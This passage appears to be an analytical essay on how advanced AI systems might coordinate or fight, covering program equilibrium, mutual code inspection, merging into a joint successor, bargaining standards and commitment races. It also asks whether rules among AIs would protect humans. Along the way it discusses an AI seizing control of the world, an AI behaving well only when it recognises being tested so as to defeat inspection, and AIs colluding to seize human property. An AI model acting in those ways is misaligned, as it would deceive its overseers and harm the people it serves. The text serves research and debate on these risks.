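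An AI system that controlled everything would not need agreed rules, since it would have nobody to agree with. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough and use its head start to take control of the world, though they call the question hard. But only the winner could do without agreement, and only after the contest. Suppose five equally strong systems fight until one controls everything, and the fighting destroys a quarter of the 100 units they are fighting over. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning 75 units, or 15 on average, when it could have kept 20 by agreeing not to fight. Shifting power also gives a system a motive to attack early when it sees a rival pulling ahead.

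### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models mutual inspection as a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, systems A and B both go ahead with a dangerous experiment if they choose once. Suppose instead that A submits the program "If B's program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise go ahead."

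| Program that B submits | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| "Always go ahead" | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 1 | 1 |
| "Always hold back" | Goes ahead | Holds back | 5 | 0 |

B can't get more than 3, so it has no reason to submit anything else, and the same is true for A. They cooperate in a single meeting, with no reputation to protect and no later round in which to punish a cheat. (If both submit "Always go ahead", that is an equilibrium too.)

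This program is brittle. If B's version does exactly the same thing but contains one extra space, A goes ahead. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids the problem. It holds back with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies the result. Two such programs start simulating each other, but each step has a 10% chance of ending the chain, and every program in the chain then holds back. A player who always went ahead against this program would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.4, well below the 3 each gets when both hold back.

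A program can also look for a proof that the other player will hold back. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study one that holds back only if it finds such a proof within a length limit. If that limit is large enough, two copies of the program both hold back, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also made it hard for a parent AI to trust its successors. If a short enough proof existed that both copies hold back, both would find it and both would hold back. That conditional statement can be proved from the copies' axioms, and by Löb's theorem, so can the conclusion that both hold back. Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown this result, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it by computer.

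They also worked out what happens when this cautious program meets its trusting counterpart, which holds back unless it can prove that the other will go ahead. The cautious program goes ahead and the trusting one holds back, so the trusting one gets 0. A system that relies on inspection is therefore safer if it holds back only when it can prove that the other will too.

Inspection helps only if it reveals what the other system will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their behaviour without changing what the other observes, programs that don't randomise can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which here means that both go ahead. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested could change its behaviour in this way.

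Inspection can also work in some cases. Suppose B secretly plans to go ahead, and A has a chance *d* of exposing the plan. If A exposes it, A goes ahead too and B gets 1. Otherwise B gets 5. B's average is 5 − 4*d*, so B gains nothing by cheating once *d* reaches 0.5. But if going ahead alone were worth 101, perhaps because it led to lasting control of everything, *d* would have to reach 0.98. Greater capability may improve inspection, but it also increases the gain from evading it.

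Current models can read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, even with the names of the strategies removed. The researchers then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another and rewrite them after each series of games. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first series and much less later, when the agents relied on how the opponent had played. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

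Being able to read each other's code did not guarantee that agents would cooperate in the long run. In a simulated population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could end up taking over. In a harder game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both. All the agents in these games were short Python programs, and nobody can yet read a neural network in the same way. A network's partner would also need to know that the network it was shown is the one that will act.

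Mutual inspection is better at enforcing an agreement than at replacing one. Tennenholtz's players have to accept a common programming language and a computer that runs the programs as submitted, and they have to choose among many equilibria. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst, a payoff of 1 in this game. For example, A could always hold back while B goes ahead half the time. A would get 1.5 on average, B would get 4, and neither could gain by changing its program. B prefers this deal, while A prefers the even one. They can check whether a deal will hold by reading each other's code, but they still have to agree on which deal to make.

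### Merging, or building a successor together

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Dai (2008) points out in *trade or merge?* that companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the company acting in the owners' interests. Dai suspects that merging would be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

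The paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser would have to choose the merged AI's goals carefully. Suppose they have 100 kilograms of wire, and a paperclip takes a gram while a staple takes half a gram. A merged AI that valued a paperclip and a staple equally would make 200,000 staples and no paperclips. If its goal were the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of staples, it would use half the wire for each. The paperclip maximiser would accept only something like the second goal, so the two still have to bargain, and the bargain has to cover everything either of them will ever want.

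If the two parties build the new AI jointly, neither has to understand the other's mind. As a LessWrong commenter describes it, they bargain over a design, build the AI where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources to it, and then shut down. If each hands over 1% at a time, a party that stops early gains very little. One of them might only pretend to shut down, but by then the new AI would hold nearly all the resources.

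In the fictional *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a superintelligence called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%. Human institutions distribute the rest. Consensus-1 replaces courts and police, but someone still had to agree on the terms it enforces.

Both routes therefore replace a lasting set of rules with one founding agreement. That might suit systems that change quickly, because their successors would not have to keep renewing a treaty. The merged AI would still have to preserve its goal as it revised itself, and it would have no rival to catch its mistakes.

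Some AIs might also be unable to join. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not. If being able to merge matters a lot, the AIs most obedient to humans would be at a disadvantage.

### Whether to leave the terms to the systems

Each of these alternatives except domination leaves the parties with terms to settle. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, thinks we cannot safely delegate that problem even to very intelligent systems. Torges argues that greater skill would not reliably prevent bargaining from failing, and good values do not prevent it either. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and they still came close to one.

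But there can be several reasonable ways to divide something. Suppose the two maximisers are sharing 100 units of wire, and the staple maximiser can use at most 50. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives them 50 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the paperclip maximiser receives about 67 units and the staple maximiser about 33. If each insists on the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total.

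If the parties tried to agree on a standard first, they would have to bargain over which one, because every standard favours somebody, and then over how to choose. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". The parties may also start from different beliefs, so that one takes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

Torges expects these mismatches to be worse between systems that developers have trained separately, and cites human results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers among Western university students usually range from 42% to 48%, but across 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. People who have learned different standards of fairness may therefore fail to agree even when both would gain. Torges accepts that advanced AIs might reason their way to a standard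 they can all accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such AIs.

Developers may be better placed to settle the matter beforehand, partly because they don't yet know which system will be stronger. Suppose one arrangement will give the stronger system 70 units and the weaker one 30, another will do the reverse, and conflict will leave each with 10. A system that knows it is the stronger will hold out for 70. A developer who doesn't know expects 50 from either arrangement, and mainly wants to avoid the conflict that would leave its system with 10.

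According to Torges, developers could train separate systems to be compatible or build a single system together. Torges prefers a joint system, which would leave no AIs to bargain with one another, but thinks the cost of combining organisations will push developers towards separate, compatible ones. Developers could, for instance, test new systems against existing ones before release or hold tournaments between companies' systems. The case for acting early is good, but it relies on companies not knowing who will win the race, and that will not last. Once a company is confident of winning, it has the same reason to hold out for 70 as the stronger system would.

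### Commitments made too soon

A system that can visibly bind itself can make trustworthy promises, but also very effective threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs that choose actions only by their consequences could face pressure to commit before they have thought enough, because whoever commits later has to adapt.

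In Kokotajlo's example, two young AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use the two standards of fairness from the wire problem, one following Nash's definition and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might not foresee this in time, because the pressure is to commit before one is wise enough to do so, and an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

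Others have found commitment races hard to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by refusing to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from escalating into disaster.

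AI systems may be able to make such clashes less destructive without agreeing on what is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash, they will estimate how a war would have ended and divide the wire accordingly instead of fighting. If war would have left each with 20 units out of 100, they could end up with as much as 50 each.

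This requires less of the parties than a full settlement, but they still have to agree to it. DiGiovanni warns that AIs or the humans overseeing them might first lock in commitments that rule it out. In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make such arrangements more likely.

### If the ability to coordinate grows gradually

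The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees, will probably grow step by step, and will differ from one AI to another. He objects that discussions of merging and mind-reading often treat them as abilities that a superintelligence simply has. He expects some AIs eventually to coordinate far better than humans, but he doesn't think greater intelligence will automatically bring this ability. The tests of current agents fit this view, since knowing who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than knowing its reasoning ability did.

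Barnett thinks humans will probably hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than we do, and that by then people would have seen some of the harms and had a chance to pull back. Barnett also expects law and trade to survive among parties with different goals and unequal strength, because even the strong usually lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war. One commenter correctly replies that an ability can grow continuously and still end with many AIs acting as one. That growth could take only a few months if AI systems are speeding up their own development.

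If Barnett is right, there will be a period when AI systems can do enormous damage but can't yet inspect one another's minds or merge reliably. Agreed rules would be most useful then. If inspection and merging later came to work well, the need for rules might fall, so this would be another case where the need rises with capability and then drops.

### Rules from above or from below

Even a well-written rule may fail under competition. An AI safety researcher who writes as plex argued, in a published conversation with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, that systems that devote fewer resources to looking after others will gradually displace those that devote more. plex's example comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run spaceships and treat their human passengers well. If the Minds were competing for power and a rule required each to carry 100,000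 conscious humans, they would do so in whatever way used the fewest resources.

Even a slow effect can be decisive. Suppose two systems start out equal, but one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9% because it devotes some resources to humans. The more selfish system would be about 2.5 times as large as the other after 100 years and 96 times as large after 500. A penalty that cut the selfish system's growth by one percentage point would remove its advantage. plex thinks such penalties require a unified system at the top that punishes defectors, just as the Minds in the novels would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. The growth argument is weaker if resources run out, or if a smaller system can easily defend itself against a larger one.

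Tang accepted that a determined outsider defeats a community that cannot punish it, but proposed building from the bottom up. People would first learn to control present-day systems, such as the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Local communities would then run AI "Kamis", stewards that care only about their own community and that nobody can manipulate. Each level would settle what it could and pass the rest upwards, as in Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Tang thinks moral questions are far easier to settle at a local scale, and that enough of the major players could restrain a reckless one, especially if defence becomes easier than attack.

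plex liked most of these steps but doubted that a powerful Kami would stay limited, because a capable system tends to seek more influence and companies would earn more from systems without limits. It is also cheaper to hide how far a system has gone in that direction than to detect it. Tang pointed to Freon, which manufacturers gave up under an international agreement that set a deadline before the alternatives were commercially viable. plex replied that replacing Freon cost little, and that nobody has ever held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance.

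Tang and plex disagree less than their starting points suggest. Both want a stable system that stops the worst behaviour and otherwise leaves plenty of freedom, and both would count it as success if people could coordinate well enough to notice that the next step was unsafe and not take it. Tang offers more on how the rules could win people's support, but plex seems right that local stewards would still need a way to deal with a system that belongs to no community and accepts none of their rules.

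### Whether the rules would protect humans

Rules that keep the peace among AI systems might not protect anyone else. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful in *Prefer Law To Values*, where he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they need their neighbours to respect property but not to share their values. Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable life if the robots use the same law with us as with each other.

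Dai replies that AIs able to merge would need no law among themselves, so there would be none for us to share. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be in danger even if the AIs did have laws. Without negotiating, two AIs could agree to leave each other's property alone and treat everything humans own as unclaimed. Neither would consider the other a thief for robbing us, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Humans also could not join the AIs' more secure arrangements, because we could not inspect an AI's mind or tell whether a proposed design for a joint successor was honest. The If Anyone Builds It supplement makes one exception, for the possibility that some AI already cares about us.

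*Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* argues that AIs have a selfish reason to protect all sentient beings, meaning those with experiences of their own. If a community protects only some of them, it may later change its mind about which ones count, and any member could then lose protection. A rule that covers all sentient beings reduces that risk. mishka's argument requires that some of the AIs be sentient, have experiences that last, and want to go on having them, and that such AIs keep enough influence as the community changes.

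The protection this offers depends on how likely later exclusion is. Suppose ten AIs hold 10 units each and humans hold 5. If the AIs seize and divide the human share, each gains 0.5. If the seizure also gives each AI an extra chance *e* of losing its own 10 units in a later purge, it expects to lose 10*e*, so leaving humans alone is better when *e* is above 5%. If humans held 50 units instead, each AI would gain 5, and *e* would have to exceed 50%. Fear of exclusion can protect a modest human share much more easily than a large one. Humans now own nearly everything, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would be especially unwilling to keep honouring that ownership.

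*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, makes a similar case for law in general. In a large group, anyone who plots to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported and punished. A successful robbery also sets a precedent for robbing other minorities, and many who took part might belong to the next one. Neither obstacle depends on kindness, so both might restrain AIs as well as people. But according to the post, they are weaker where society has one obvious dividing line. If everyone expects others to take sides along that line, plotters hardly need to recruit, and the victors can treat the robbery as a special case that threatens none of them. In the example, *e* would then fall towards zero.

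The line between humans and AIs is very obvious. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends blurring it by having humans and robots live among each other, form mixed alliances, and use the same institutions with as few formal distinctions as possible. A wide range of robots and of humans partly merged with machines would blur it further. Blurring the line might make a pact against humans harder to organise, but the AIs could still draw a line based on strength and leave out anyone too weak to resist.

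Other critics question Hanson's choice of law over values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI that wants us to be happy would be far better than one that merely trades with us. One of Hanson's readers asked why we would not also give robots other good values if we can build them to obey the law. Hanson could answer that a law is easier to agree on than the right values, and that it can hold among parties who will never share a goal.

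Humans have the most say over such a law while AI systems still depend on us. But the law would have to hold after that dependence ended, when the AIs might gain by breaking it and we could no longer punish them. An AI that cared about humans could object on our behalf, but its influence would depend on how much power it had relative to the other AIs.
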